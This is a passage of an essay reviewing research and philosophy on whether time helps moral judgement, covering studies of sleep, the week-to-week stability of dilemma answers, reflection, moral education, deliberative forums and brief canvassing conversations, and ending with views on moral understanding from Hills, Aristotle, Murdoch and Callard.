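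Their choices in these dilemmas barely changed. Students who stayed awake chose the sacrifice in 56% of the trolley-type dilemmas in the morning and 53% in the afternoon, and in 12% and then 9% of the footbridge-type dilemmas. The REM group went from 60% to 68% on the trolley type, but it had only 17 people. On the footbridge type, where the researchers expected the larger effect, it went from 14% to 11%. By the researchers' approximate Bayes factors, the data were more than thirty times as likely if neither sleep nor the time of day affected these choices.

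The students rated the sacrifices as less morally acceptable in the afternoon, whether or not they had slept. The change was small. Among those who stayed awake, the average for trolley-type dilemmas fell from 2.73 to 2.42 on a scale from 0 to 7. Only the REM group's ratings of footbridge-type dilemmas rose, from 2.80 to 3.50, but the analysis found no evidence that the groups differed.

Cellini and colleagues suggest that the passage of time may have let students revise their ratings in line with their norms and beliefs. Their rival explanation is that students learned from the first session. By the afternoon, students had already judged twelve cases of killing one person to save others, and they may have used those answers as a reference point. The experiment had no group that judged both sets in the same morning, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

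Each session also included eight everyday problems, in which the students said whether they would steal, lie or break some other obligation for their own advantage. Their choices on these problems did change. Those who stayed awake chose the violation 37% of the time in the morning and 49% in the afternoon, and the analysis found an increase across the groups as a whole. The students didn't rate such acts as any more acceptable than before. It is harder to see the stricter afternoon ratings of killing as a sign of maturing judgement when, over the same eight hours, students also became more willing to commit these violations.

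The morning and afternoon sets contained different problems, so the experiment can't show whether anyone changed her mind about a particular case. It also tested a nap rather than a night's sleep. The REM group averaged only eleven minutes of REM sleep, and Cellini and colleagues acknowledge that more might have had a stronger effect.

### The same dilemmas a week later

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, analysed answers from 288 people, nearly all British, who judged the same six dilemmas online twice, six to eight days apart. In each dilemma, an agent could cause one person's death to save five others. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "Definitely should do it" to "Definitely should not do it", with "Neither" in the middle. The researchers changed the agents' names for the second session to make people less likely to recognise the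 stories and repeat their earlier answers.

About half of the ratings (49%) changed, by an average of nearly two points. Fourteen percent crossed the midpoint, so that someone who had said the agent should act now said the agent should not, or the reverse. These reversals averaged 3.56 points, more than half the scale. Another 11% moved onto or off the midpoint.

More than half of the participants (54%) reversed at least one of their six judgements, but most of those reversed only one, and only about 5% of the whole sample reversed three or more. How often people reversed also depended on the dilemma. A fifth of participants reversed their judgement of the least stable one, in which a visitor to a chemical plant can push a switch that sends poisonous gas away from five workers and towards one. Only 8% reversed their judgement of the most stable one, in which a surgeon can kill a healthy patient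 during an operation and use the organs to save five others. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020), a master's thesis from the same project, gives the wording of the dilemmas.

Rehren found that people's judgements about these dilemmas were about as stable as their answers to two standard questionnaires about moral values. He had expected the dilemma judgements to be less stable, because philosophers designed the dilemmas to be hard. The comparison is rough, since the questionnaire data came from other studies with different scales and different gaps between sessions.

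Changing an answer after a week is reasonable if the person has found a good reason for it. To see how often this had happened, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited everyone back for a third session a week after the second, and analysed the responses of 241 people. They reasoned that a change based on good reasons should generally last. Instead, people who had changed a rating between the first two sessions were more likely to change again, with odds about five times those of people who had not.

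When asked directly, nearly half of the participants (46.5%) said they had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them with someone outside the study, but only 16.2% said this had changed their mind about any of them. Some of those who reported a change of mind had given the same ratings throughout, and the group as a whole accounted for just 19% of the rating reversals between the first two sessions. People who scored higher on tests of open-mindedness and reflective thinking were not consistently more likely to change their answers.

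### Unsteady views or unsteady ratings

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong conclude from these results that most of the changes probably did not come from reasons. They are more cautious about whether people's moral judgements really are unstable, because *measurement error* could produce the same results. A person's rating may differ from her actual view because she misread the story, clicked carelessly or had no clear idea what separates a 3 from a 5.

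The experiment's most striking finding, that people who changed once were likelier to change again, is what we should expect from random error. Imagine that 100 people judge one dilemma every week. Seventy-two have firm views and always give the same answer, while the other 28 answer as if tossing a coin. In the second week, half of the 28 will switch sides, which gives 14 reversals, the same rate as in the experiment. In the third week, 7 of those 14 will switch again, or 50%. Of the 86 people who didn't switch the first time, only 7 will switch now, or 8%. Having changed once therefore predicts changing again, even though nobody has reconsidered anything.

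The 28 could be torn between the two sides, which would mean their moral judgements are unstable, or they could have firm views and pay no attention to the screen, and the ratings would look the same either way. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong excluded people who failed a check of whether they were reading the instructions, but someone can pass that check and still rush through the sixth dilemma.

The size of the reversals, 3.56 points, also doesn't show whether they were slips. If a person picked two ratings at random and they fell on opposite sides of the midpoint, the ratings would differ by four points on average.

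The experiment measures how much judgements differ after a week, but not how much of the difference the week causes, because all its sessions were about a week apart. A control group that judged the dilemmas again after twenty minutes would have helped. If that group also reversed 14% of its answers, the week would have contributed nothing, and the reversals would reflect carelessness or indecision that was there from the start. If it reversed only 3%, something about the week must have mattered, such as forgetting the first answer or being in a different mood.

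The evidence that people did not change their answers for reasons is stronger, but it has a gap. The researchers asked whether people had thought about the dilemmas "outside of your participation in this research". Someone might have read the story about the gas a second time, noticed that the lone worker had no say in the matter and changed her answer on the spot. She would truthfully have said no to the researchers' question, even though her reason might have been a good one. The following week she might have found a different consideration more striking and changed back, so her new answer would be counted as one that did not persist. The results make it unlikely that many people spent the week coming to a new and lasting view, but they are weaker evidence of what people were thinking when they gave each answer.

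Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also mention, but did not test, the possibility that circumstances affect people's judgements. A participant may have been tired in one session and cheerful in the next, or have heard a friend's opinion in between. If so, a week changes moral judgements mostly by changing the conditions in which people make them, and we would expect their answers to move back and forth rather than steadily in one direction.

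### A few minutes' thought

If a week's delay brings so little lasting change in moral judgements, extra time spent thinking might do more. Experimenters have tested this over seconds and minutes, which are much easier to control than weeks.

In *Time and moral judgment* (Suter and Hertwig, 2011), 67 psychology students judged ten dilemmas. After reading each one, half the students had at most eight seconds to answer, and the others had to deliberate for three minutes. The time made a difference in three dilemmas, in which someone must use force on an innocent person as a means of saving others, for example by throwing a passenger out of an overcrowded lifeboat. Students in a hurry rejected these acts 52% of the time, compared with 31% for those who deliberated. Answers to the other seven dilemmas didn't differ significantly.

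In a second experiment, with 80 students, Suter and Hertwig set no time limits. They told half of the students to answer quickly and intuitively and the other half to take as long as they liked. The results were almost the same as in the first experiment, at 50% and 32%. Yet the students who could take their time averaged only twelve seconds per answer, compared with about four and a half seconds for the others and the three minutes of compulsory thought in the first experiment. So if thinking changed the students' judgements at all, most of the change came almost immediately.

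Another 34 students spent three minutes on a distracting task before they answered, so time passed without their working on the dilemma. They also said no 31% of the time. Suter and Hertwig take this as a sign that unconscious thought can also overrule a first reaction. But the students had up to 35 seconds to read each dilemma before the distraction began, which is plenty of time to get past a gut feeling, since twelve seconds was enough in the second experiment.

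Ham and van den Bos made a bolder claim for distraction in *On unconscious morality* (2010). They gave people a complex version of the footbridge dilemma and had them decide at once, after three minutes of conscious thought or after three minutes of distraction. The distracted people were the most willing to accept the sacrifice. This conflicts with Suter and Hertwig's result, in which distraction and deliberation led to the same answers. It also relies on the theory of unconscious thought, which fared badly in large replications. Even if distraction makes people more willing to push a man off a bridge, it may not help them choose better, because the dilemma has no agreed best answer, unlike the choices of car or flat in those replications.

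Studies of quick and slow answers don't agree on the direction of the change either. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports on research in which people who thought about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences. In Suter and Hertwig's study, students moved away from the norm against harming an innocent person when they had longer to think. The results may differ partly because people in the first study thought specifically about their reasons, while the students just had more time.

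People may also answer differently in a hurry because they want to look good. *Rushing to Appear Virtuous* (Protzko, Zedelius and Schooler, 2019) reports that time pressure increases socially desirable responding. A student with eight seconds to decide about the lifeboat may say no because others are less likely to disapprove of that answer. Her answer after three minutes would then be franker, but not necessarily better thought out.

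In *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment* (2012), Paxton, Ungar and Greene found a cleverer way to test moral reasoning without agreed right answers. They had people read about consensual incest between adult siblings, which most readers condemn at once, along with either a strong or a weak argument that it was morally acceptable. Some people had two minutes to reflect before they gave their judgement. Whatever the truth about incest, someone who reasons well should find a strong argument more persuasive than a weak one. The researchers reported that the argument's strength made more difference when people had time to reflect, which would be evidence that reflection improves moral thinking.

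The finding has not held up. Herec, Sýkora and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in two preregistered studies of Czech students. In the first study, of 347 students, neither the strength of the argument nor the time to reflect affected the ratings. In the second, of 717, the stronger argument had a very small effect, which was no larger for students who had two minutes to think. The researchers conclude that the benefit of reflection either doesn't exist or depends on the setting or the people tested.

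Another experiment in the original paper tried to make people more reflective by giving them arithmetic problems with a tempting wrong answer before they judged moral dilemmas. In one problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. People who did these problems first gave more utilitarian answers to the dilemmas. FORRT's record of replications lists two further failed attempts in its entry for this paper, *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*. In at least one of them, the arithmetic did not make people's answers more utilitarian.

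These experiments offer no dependable evidence that a short period of reflection improves a moral judgement, so they give us no firm baseline for measuring what a longer delay might add. They also don't show that thinking is useless in ethics, because two minutes alone with a single argument is unlike the way most people change their minds, and the students may have met the arguments about incest before.

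### Judging after too little sleep

Sleep loss might seem to offer better evidence on whether it helps to sleep on a moral question. In *Moral decision-making at night and the impact of night work*, Sunde, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave 30 young adults a standard test of moral reasoning at 3:30 am, during the second of three simulated night shifts. The participants worked two sets of these shifts, under different lighting, and took the test once in each set. They took it again in the daytime, three days after their last shift.

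In this test, the Defining Issues Test, people read five dilemmas and rate how important twelve considerations are to each decision. Their score for principled reasoning depends on how much weight they give to justice and fairness, as opposed to keeping the rules or looking after someone's personal interests. The score averaged about 46 during the night shifts and 51 in the daytime, and people gave more weight to rules at night. The difference from the daytime was clearest under warm white light and was not significant under bluer light, which tends to keep people alert. However, the two kinds of light did not differ significantly from each other.

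The daytime test always came last, so practice may have contributed to the higher scores. Only 20 of the 30 participants provided usable results from all three tests. The scoring is also based on a theory, from a tradition in psychology begun by Lawrence Kohlberg, that reasoning from universal principles is more mature than reasoning from rules and social order. Someone who thinks a nurse on a night shift ought to stick closely to the rules could interpret the same results as good sense.

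Earlier research, which Sunde and colleagues summarise, is mixed. People took longer to answer emotionally difficult dilemmas after 53 hours awake, but another study found no such effect after one night without sleep. People who slept only two and a half hours a night for five days relied more on rules and less on principles. Other studies suggest that people who are short of sleep are worse at noticing that a situation raises a moral issue. This may be the most serious effect in practice, because people don't deliberate about issues they haven't noticed.

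Even if tired people do reason worse about ethics, it doesn't follow that a normal night's sleep adds insight. Sleep may only restore the ability they had before, as a meal does for someone who is bad at arithmetic when hungry. The experiments on sleep loss compare tired people with rested people. To find out whether sleep does more than restore ability, researchers would need a design like the one Schönauer and her colleagues used for magic tricks, in which some people sleep after first seeing the problem and others sleep before seeing it.

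If the daughter considering a care home has been up all night with her father in hospital, she has good reason to sleep before deciding. But if she is already well rested, the research on sleep loss gives her no reason to wait another night, let alone a month.

### Using a delay to test a judgement

A delay can expose mistakes in moral judgement even when nobody knows the correct answers. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that two incompatible judgements of the same act in the same circumstances can't both be correct, so when someone reverses her answer without having learned anything new, at least one of her two answers must be wrong. If 14% of pairs of answers are reversals, then at least 7% of all the answers are mistaken. The researchers worry about what this means for moral theories that rest on judgements about cases, but a reversal is also useful to the person who made it, because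 before she asked herself again, she had no sign that her first answer was unreliable.

Nothing in the experiment favours the second week's judgements over the first week's. Someone who finds she has changed her mind needs a further reason to prefer one of her answers, such as remembering that she was exhausted or angry when she gave the other. Without one, the sensible response is to hold both views less confidently and put off any action she couldn't undo.

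Asking a question only twice misses many unsettled judgements. In the example with 100 people, 28 had no settled view, but only 14 of them changed their answer at the second session. The other 14 happened to give the same answer twice, so they could not be told apart from people with settled views. A third session would identify 7 of those, and a fourth 3 or 4 more. Someone who wants to know whether she has a settled view about a hard case should therefore ask herself on several occasions, preferably in different moods and places.

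Unlike most of the benefits of a break, this one does seem to need time. A person who answers again after five minutes will remember what she said and probably repeat it. Even with a week between answers, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong changed the names in their stories for this reason. Someone preoccupied with a question in her own life won't forget her answer in a week, and her circumstances will also have changed. If the daughter decides on Sunday that her father should stay at home and the following Sunday that he should move, she has to work out whether she is wavering or whether his fall in the kitchen gave her a good reason to reconsider. She can make that easier by writing down her reasons each time and comparing them.

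A judgement may be wrong even if a person gives it every time they are asked. A landlord who refuses to let rooms to foreigners, for example, might give the same answer every week for thirty years.

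## Do moral education and public deliberation need weeks or months?

Waiting may do nothing for a landlord like that. Teachers and organisers of public debates also give people new cases to think about and other people to argue with, usually over weeks. If the extra time itself helps, twelve hours of discussion should do more good spread over two months than over two days. Educators have run hundreds of trials of moral education but have seldom compared those two timetables.

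### Scoring reasons instead of answers

Lawrence Kohlberg studied moral reasoning by interviewing people about dilemmas. In the best known, a man called Heinz can't afford a drug to save his dying wife and considers stealing it. Kohlberg was more interested in people's reasons than in what they thought Heinz should do. *Validity study using factor analyses on the Defining Issues Test-2* (Choi, Han and colleagues, 2020) describes the three levels into which he sorted those reasons. At the *preconventional* level, people think about punishment and personal benefit, so they might point out that Heinz could go to prison. At the *conventional* level, they appeal to relationships and social norms, so they might say that a good husband would take the drug or that theft is illegal. At the *postconventional* level, which Kohlberg considered the most developed, they ask whether universal principles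 justify the law itself.

Because interviews take a long time to conduct and score, the psychologist James Rest and his co-workers devised the Defining Issues Test, the questionnaire that the night-shift workers took. People taking it judge ready-made reasons instead of producing their own. The principled reasoning it scores corresponds to Kohlberg's postconventional level.

Rest's group also dropped Kohlberg's idea that people jump from one stage to the next. They thought each person uses all three kinds of reason, and that development is a gradual shift in how often she uses each. Choi and colleagues looked for support for this view in the answers of 39,409 American undergraduates. A statistical model with one general scale of moral development running through all the items fitted better than a model with three separate kinds of reason and no general scale. But the study didn't follow anyone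 over time, so it can't show whether people progress smoothly or in leaps.

*Beyond cognitive measures*, a study of medical school admissions, describes the test as identifying the types of moral arguments a person finds persuasive. According to Choi and colleagues, scores predict moral behaviour and measure something distinct from political orientation. *Regression of Moral Reasoning during Medical Education* attributes 30% to 50% of the variation in scores to level of education.

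A score on the Defining Issues Test doesn't show who has reached the right answer. *To kill or not to kill*, a review of tests of moral decision-making, considers the test a possible gold standard but warns that it is less useful for comparing morally mature people, who may disagree because some are utilitarians and others are not. The score also doesn't show whether someone could have thought of the reasons herself. A student may recognise that a right to life matters more than the risk of prison, but be unable to tell a friend why it outweighs the chemist's property. Moral understanding includes being able to explain why, and an interview tests that ability more directly than a ranking does.

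### Courses of different lengths

Schlaefli, Rest and Thoma's classic review, *Does Moral Education Improve Moral Judgment?* (1985), pooled 55 studies that used the Defining Issues Test to evaluate programmes lasting from a few hours to a year. Moral dilemma discussions and psychological development programmes had modest average effects. Adults of 24 and over gained more than younger students. The "optimal" programme length was about three to twelve weeks.

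This suggests that a few hours may be too little, but it doesn't support the idea that more time is always better, since programmes longer than twelve weeks had no advantage. The longer programmes may also have differed in other ways. A year-long programme was perhaps more likely to be a social studies or humanities course, in which moral dilemmas were only part of the work.

Later reviews confirm that teaching can change moral outcomes, but they don't agree on how long it should take. The best evidence that it works comes from *Education is Effective in Improving Students' Ethical and Moral Outcomes* (Basarkod and Cahill, 2024), a preregistered review of 66 randomised trials with 9,978 students. Students who took a programme did better than control groups on measures of moral sensitivity, judgement, motivation and character, with an average effect of 0.54 on a scale almost identical to d.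 Programmes that included discussion did better than those in which students only listened or read, and the same was true in trials that directly compared two kinds of ethics teaching. *Effectiveness of moral developmental interventions for youth engaged in delinquent behavior* (Heynen, Hoogsteder and colleagues, 2023) found an average effect of 0.39 on young offenders' moral judgement across eleven studies.

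*A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Character Education Programs* (Brown, McGrath and colleagues, 2023) pooled 214 studies with more than 300,000 participants and found a smaller average effect, 0.24. Single-session programmes had larger effects than longer ones. We should expect the reverse if character needs months to form, but researchers may tend to test single sessions on narrower outcomes, and sooner afterwards, than year-long school programmes.

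Some ethics teachers think the deeper changes are slow. Gulseren and Turner (2019), in *Evidence Review of Business Ethics Interventions*, describe a proposal by Thorne that students can learn to notice and analyse moral issues through fairly intellectual training, whereas moral motivation and character need more time and effort. This is plausible, because a person can learn what a conflict of interest is in an afternoon and still need years before she reliably declares her own. But programmes that aim at character are less common because they are harder to run. The proposal also doesn't separate the practice that forms a habit from the months over which people usually practise.

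Years of training don't automatically raise scores on the Defining Issues Test, either. *Regression of Moral Reasoning during Medical Education* reports a decline in medical students, who see more illness and death in those years than most people do in decades. That experience may teach them things the test doesn't measure, and it may also teach them to stick to the rules.

### More hours or more weeks?

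Courses that last more weeks usually include more teaching. A class that meets for ninety minutes a week for eight weeks has twelve hours of discussion, so if its students do better than those at a three-hour workshop, the extra nine hours may be the whole reason.

A 2017 meta-analysis of 83 studies of business ethics courses by Medeiros and colleagues, as summarised by Gulseren and Turner, found that programmes of four to nine hours worked better than shorter or longer ones. This is compatible with an optimum of three to twelve weeks, because a class that meets for an hour a week for seven weeks falls within both ranges. We can't tell from comparing such a class with a single lecture whether the students needed seven hours or seven weeks.

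*A meta‐analysis of forgiveness education interventions’ effects on forgiveness and anger* predicts that forgiveness education will work better over longer periods, partly because earlier reviews found that more sessions led to more forgiveness and partly because of the spacing effect. But the spacing experiments kept the amount of teaching equal, while a programme with more sessions normally includes more teaching, so the earlier reviews' finding does not separate the effect of a longer period from the effect of more teaching.

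Of these reviews, *Bioethical knowledge in students and health professionals* comes closest to making the right comparison. It describes some training for practising professionals as intensive and some as continuing over time, and calls all of it "equally effective". But the programmes differed greatly in format, and nobody had randomly assigned professionals to take the same course quickly or slowly. Two different courses can be equally effective even if spreading out either one would make it more effective.

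The studies are often too weak to detect lasting change. Of the 26 studies in *Effectiveness of medical ethics education*, five described random assignment and eight followed people up months or years later. Only one tested participants before and after the teaching, included a control group and then followed everyone up. Gulseren and Turner also report that effects were larger when a course's teacher also evaluated it, which is a reason to suspect that some published gains are overstated.

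### A weekend or several

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the *deliberative poll*, a form of public deliberation. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing materials and bring them together, typically for one weekend, to talk in small groups and question experts. Participants then answer the survey again. A *citizens' assembly* also selects its members at random, but it usually meets over several weekends and has to agree on recommendations. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, with 99 members and a chair, considered the country's constitutional ban on abortion over five weekends between November 2016 and April 2017.

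Comparing Ireland's assembly with a weekend poll couldn't isolate the effect of the months between the assembly's first and last meetings, because the Irish members had several times as many days of discussion, heard more witnesses and had to vote on detailed proposals. Between weekends, they also went home to a national debate about abortion.

Official guidance favours the longer format. *Good practice principles for deliberative processes for public decision making*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), recommends at least four full days in person, unless organisers can justify less, because most policy problems are complex and people need time to learn, weigh the evidence and develop informed recommendations. It also recommends leaving time between meetings for individual learning and reflection. The four days could run consecutively, from Thursday to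 Sunday, so only the advice about time between meetings supports spreading deliberation over a longer period.

That advice rests on experience of running such events. The OECD drew up its principles by collecting evidence on past processes, reading the literature and comparing existing practices and sets of principles. Organisers' experience is useful, but if most of them have left gaps between sessions, they have had little chance to find out what happens without those gaps.

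But people may drop out during the gaps between sessions. Democracy Technologies' *Doing deliberative democracy right* describes the Barcelona Youth Forum, which met for two months before the summer and two months after it. Its organisers admitted losing some participants. If the people who drop out are those with young children or irregular shifts, the assembly will be less representative by the time it votes.

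### One trial of several timetables

Carman, Mallery and colleagues (2015), in *Effectiveness of public deliberation methods for gathering input on issues in healthcare*, tested four deliberation formats in a randomised trial in four American cities. They asked people whether patients and doctors should be free to make any medical decision whatever the evidence says, or whether society should ever set limits. Of the 1,338 participants, 961 deliberated and 377 only read the background materials. Everyone answered questions about their knowledge and attitudes before and after.

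| Format | Time spent | Spread over | Rise in knowledge score, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 1 hour | At home | 8.1 |
| Brief meeting | 2 hours | One session | 12.5 |
| Online deliberative poll | 5 hours | Four weekly sessions | 10.7 |
| Community deliberation | 6 hours | Two meetings a week apart, with online discussion between them | 11.6 |
| Citizens' panel | 20 hours | Two and a half days | 17.2 |

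Participants gained the most knowledge in the panel, which met for the most hours, all within a long weekend. The two formats that lasted a week or more did no better than a single two-hour meeting, even though their participants spent at least twice as long on the subject. Only the panel and the two-hour meeting improved knowledge significantly more than reading alone.

The results for attitudes are no clearer evidence that spreading deliberation over a longer period helps. On five-point scales, the two spread-out formats increased the value people placed on medical evidence by 0.14 and 0.11 points relative to the control group, while the brief meeting had no significant effect. The panel increased it by 0.27 points, about twice as much as the spread-out formats. On whether research should count for more than a doctor's knowledge of the patient, the brief meeting moved people by 0.19 points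 and the four-week format by only 0.05. Only the panel shifted opinion towards putting evidence above patients' preferences.

We can't tell from these results what a gap contributes, because the formats differed in more than timing. The four-week groups met by teleconference, the panel heard from seven experts in person, and the brief meetings had no experts. The groups also discussed different numbers of cases. Carman and colleagues compared each format with reading alone, not with the other formats, and assigned people only to formats they were willing to attend. Still, if gaps of a week greatly improved deliberation, we might have expected some sign of it here.

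The four-week format does show one use for a gap between sessions. Participants thought of questions in the first two sessions, and experts recorded answers for them to hear in the third. The experts needed the time between sessions to reply because they weren't in the room to take questions directly, as they were for the panel.

Fewer recruits took part in the spread-out formats (68% in each) than in the panel (74%) or the brief meeting (75%). The spread-out formats also involved online work, so their length may not be the reason.

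The trial is less informative about moral judgement than about knowledge. All the groups discussed a case that Carman and colleagues had designed to involve moral trade-offs, in which people had to choose between a distant hospital with better results and a local one that offered personal care. None of the formats significantly changed average attitudes towards this choice. Some people may still have thought hard and changed their minds, because shifts in opposite directions would cancel out in the averages.

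The trial also left open how long the changes lasted. *Can deliberation have lasting effects?* examines an American deliberative poll held over a long weekend in 2019 and finds that participants still voted differently from a control group a year later. It attributes this to increased political engagement. If that is right, participants may have gone on reading and arguing for months, and the lasting effect would depend partly on the time they spent doing so.

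### Ten minutes on a doorstep

The strongest evidence against the need for weeks comes from brief conversations, but this research has an awkward history. In 2014 *Science* published a study by Michael LaCour and Donald Green reporting that a short talk with a canvasser could durably change people's views on gay marriage. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tried to repeat the study and found problems with its data, as Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016) recounts. The journal retracted it in May 2015.

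Broockman and Kalla then ran their own experiment. Miami-Dade County had recently passed an ordinance protecting transgender people from discrimination, and campaigners feared a backlash. According to PBS's *Face to face canvassing reduces transgender prejudice, study says*, 56 canvassers spoke with 501 voters, whom the researchers had randomly split into two groups. One group talked about transgender people for roughly ten minutes, and the other talked about recycling. Canvassers asked the first group to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, and to consider whether a transgender person's experience might be similar.

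In *Durably reducing transphobia*, Broockman and Kalla (2016) found that a brief face-to-face conversation with a canvasser reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. The change was larger than the average shift in Americans' attitudes towards gay men and lesbians between 1998 and 2012, according to Science Codex's *Brief face-to-face talk can shift anti-transgender attitudes*. Both transgender and non-transgender canvassers were effective. Voters also became more supportive of laws against discrimination.

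The three months between the conversation and the last survey can't explain the result, because the voters who had talked about recycling lived through the same three months. The conversation may have led some voters to keep thinking about the subject afterward, but nobody had to keep bringing them back to it. It also shifted their views more than a decade and a half of social change had shifted the average American's.

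Kalla and Broockman reported three further experiments in 2020, in which 230 canvassers spoke with 6,869 voters about unauthorised immigrants or transgender people. One experiment tested conversations that relied on arguments alone and found no effect. When canvassers also exchanged personal stories with voters without judging them, the conversations reduced prejudice for at least four months. The effect in that experiment was small (d = 0.08). On the bell-curve model used earlier, it would raise the share of people with a favourable attitude from 40% to about 43%. The later experiments are good evidence that a short conversation can have a lasting effect, but they are also a reason not to expect every such conversation to work as well as those in Miami.

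What the voters learned is less clear. Someone who remembers being mocked at school and realises that a transgender neighbour faces the same thing has arguably grasped a reason why the mockery is wrong. Another voter may just have liked the canvasser and felt warmer towards the group she spoke for. Both would give friendlier answers in a survey three months later. Arguments alone changed nothing, but that doesn't settle which explanation is right, because a story can convey a reason that an argument failed to get across.

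A lasting change could also be for the worse. A skilled canvasser with a moving story about a crime might make voters more hostile to immigrants for just as long, and we wouldn't say their moral understanding had improved. The landlord who turns away foreigners might rent to one after ten minutes of friendly talk. To find out whether he had understood anything, we would have to ask him why the refusals were wrong, and then see how he treated another kind of applicant, such as an unmarried mother.

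## Is elapsed time part of moral understanding or only its usual cause?

In 2009 the philosopher Alison Hills proposed a test of moral understanding that is close to asking the landlord for his reasons and then watching how he treats a different applicant. She set no minimum time for passing it. If people usually need years to pass it, there are two possible explanations.

The *causal claim* is that time matters because of what it brings, so someone who got the same things sooner would understand just as much. The *constitutive claim* is that a real past is part of what moral understanding is, so nobody could have it without one. Strong muscles illustrate the causal claim, since most people need months to build them, but they would lift the same weight if they appeared overnight. An old friendship illustrates the constitutive claim, since it couldn't appear overnight and still be old.

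### Knowing the answer and understanding it

Hills describes Eleanor, who has always enjoyed meat but has begun to see that eating it raises moral questions. She doesn't think them through. A friend she knows to be reliable tells her that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes her. If the friend is right, Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but she doesn't understand why.

Suppose eating meat is wrong because farming makes animals suffer for a minor pleasure. Hills lists six abilities that Eleanor would need to understand why it is wrong. She must be able to follow someone else's explanation and give it in her own words. She must be able to conclude from the facts about suffering that eating meat is wrong, and to work back from that conclusion to the right reason. She must also be able to do both in similar cases, such as deciding whether to buy a fur coat.

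Eleanor relied on what philosophers call *moral testimony*, another person's word on a moral question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* divide most writers on the subject into pessimists, who find something wrong with relying on it, and optimists, who consider it no more problematic than testimony about other things. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) surveys the pessimists' reasons. Perhaps there is no moral knowledge, or testimony cannot pass it on. Perhaps people should seek understanding instead, or taking moral views on trust damages their characters.

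Optimists have several replies. In his blog post *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), Richard Yetter Chappell grants that testimony yields knowledge at best, but denies that this makes it bad to rely on it. Eleanor would be better off if she also understood, but ignoring a reliable friend would deprive her of knowledge without giving her understanding. Kenneth Boyd argues in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* that testimony can give people understanding when speaker and listener work on the question together. Testimony about beauty raises the same worries, as *Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity* notes, so the problem may not be specific to morality.

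In *Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence*, Lee, Robson and Sinclair explore a position between the two camps. On this view, another person's word never makes it reasonable to form a moral judgement but sometimes makes it reasonable to revise one. If three friends whom Eleanor respects all think she is wrong about meat, she has some reason to suspect a mistake in her thinking, even if she can't yet find it.

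A deeper disagreement concerns what understanding is. Sliwa, in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, argues that it is simply the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's list of abilities can't account for the importance of first-hand experience. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass*, the abstract of a philosophy talk, raises the related objection that a person might be able to give and follow explanations and still need others to tell her what to do. Hills thinks that someone with moral understanding is her own moral compass and doesn't need such guidance.

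None of the six abilities on Hills's list has to take long to acquire. A good teacher might help Eleanor acquire them all in an afternoon, though the spacing experiments suggest she would lose some of what she had learned if she never returned to the subject. If moral understanding does take years, the reason is probably something these critics think the list leaves out.

### Experience, attention and new values

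Aristotle observed in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that young people become good at geometry and mathematics, but nobody expects them to have practical wisdom, the ability to deliberate well about how to live. A clever boy can grasp the abstractions of mathematics, but practical wisdom also requires familiarity with particular cases. That familiarity comes from experience, which takes a long time to acquire. In Aristotle's example, a man who knows that light meats are wholesome, but not which meats are light, is less likely to make anyone healthy than a man who knows only that chicken is wholesome.

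Aristotle advises listening to what older and experienced people say even when they can't prove it, because experience has "given them an eye". In Book II of the Nicomachean Ethics, he says that intellectual virtue comes mostly from teaching and so needs experience and time, while virtues of character come from habit.

In most of these passages, time matters because it brings experience. Aristotle says in Book I that it makes no difference whether a student of ethics is young in years or immature in character, since the defect isn't a matter of time. He repeats the saying that people should deliberate slowly and act quickly, but he thinks someone who takes a long time to reach a conclusion that another person reaches quickly has not deliberated excellently.

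In Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle makes a remark that is harder to explain by experience alone. He compares people who act against their better judgement to beginners in a science, who can string its phrases together without yet knowing it. The knowledge has to become part of them, he says, "and that takes time". These beginners already have the right words, and perhaps the right examples, but still need something more. Practice could supply it, though, in which case working time would matter more than elapsed time.

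The British philosopher and novelist Iris Murdoch described a moral change that doesn't seem to need new experience. *Iris Murdoch on the Morality of Attention, and the Hostile Mother-in-Law* (Maden, 2024) quotes her example. A mother, M, thinks her son has married beneath him. She behaves perfectly towards her daughter-in-law, D, but privately considers her vulgar, noisy and juvenile. After some time, M admits to herself that she is old-fashioned, possibly snobbish and certainly jealous, and decides to look again. Gradually she comes to see D as refreshingly simple, high-spirited and youthful.

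Murdoch allowed that D might have emigrated or died in the meantime, so that everything happens in M's mind. M already knows enough about D, but she has to stop her jealousy and snobbery from distorting what she knows. Murdoch thought this required patient and loving attention.

Elapsed time isn't enough on its own to change how M sees D, because Murdoch also describes a version of M who spends the same months settling into a fixed grievance and never makes the effort to look again. It's plausible that M needed months, since people rarely stop being jealous in an afternoon, but the example doesn't show whether she did. Her jealousy may have faded at its own pace, like the fixation that holds back someone working on a puzzle, or she may have needed many separate attempts to see D fairly.

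The philosopher Agnes Callard comes closest to claiming that elapsed time is part of moral understanding. She writes about *aspiration*, the work of coming to value something that one doesn't yet fully appreciate. A review of her book, *Aspiration*, gives the example of Gina, a student who wonders whether to take a course in music appreciation. Gina doesn't much value classical music, but she has glimpsed something in it. She can't say what she hopes to gain, because if she could, she would already value it.

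In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) calls Gina's kind of reason *proleptic*. It has one side that makes sense to her now and another that only the person she is trying to become could fully appreciate. Callard writes that this kind of rationality is "essentially extended in time".

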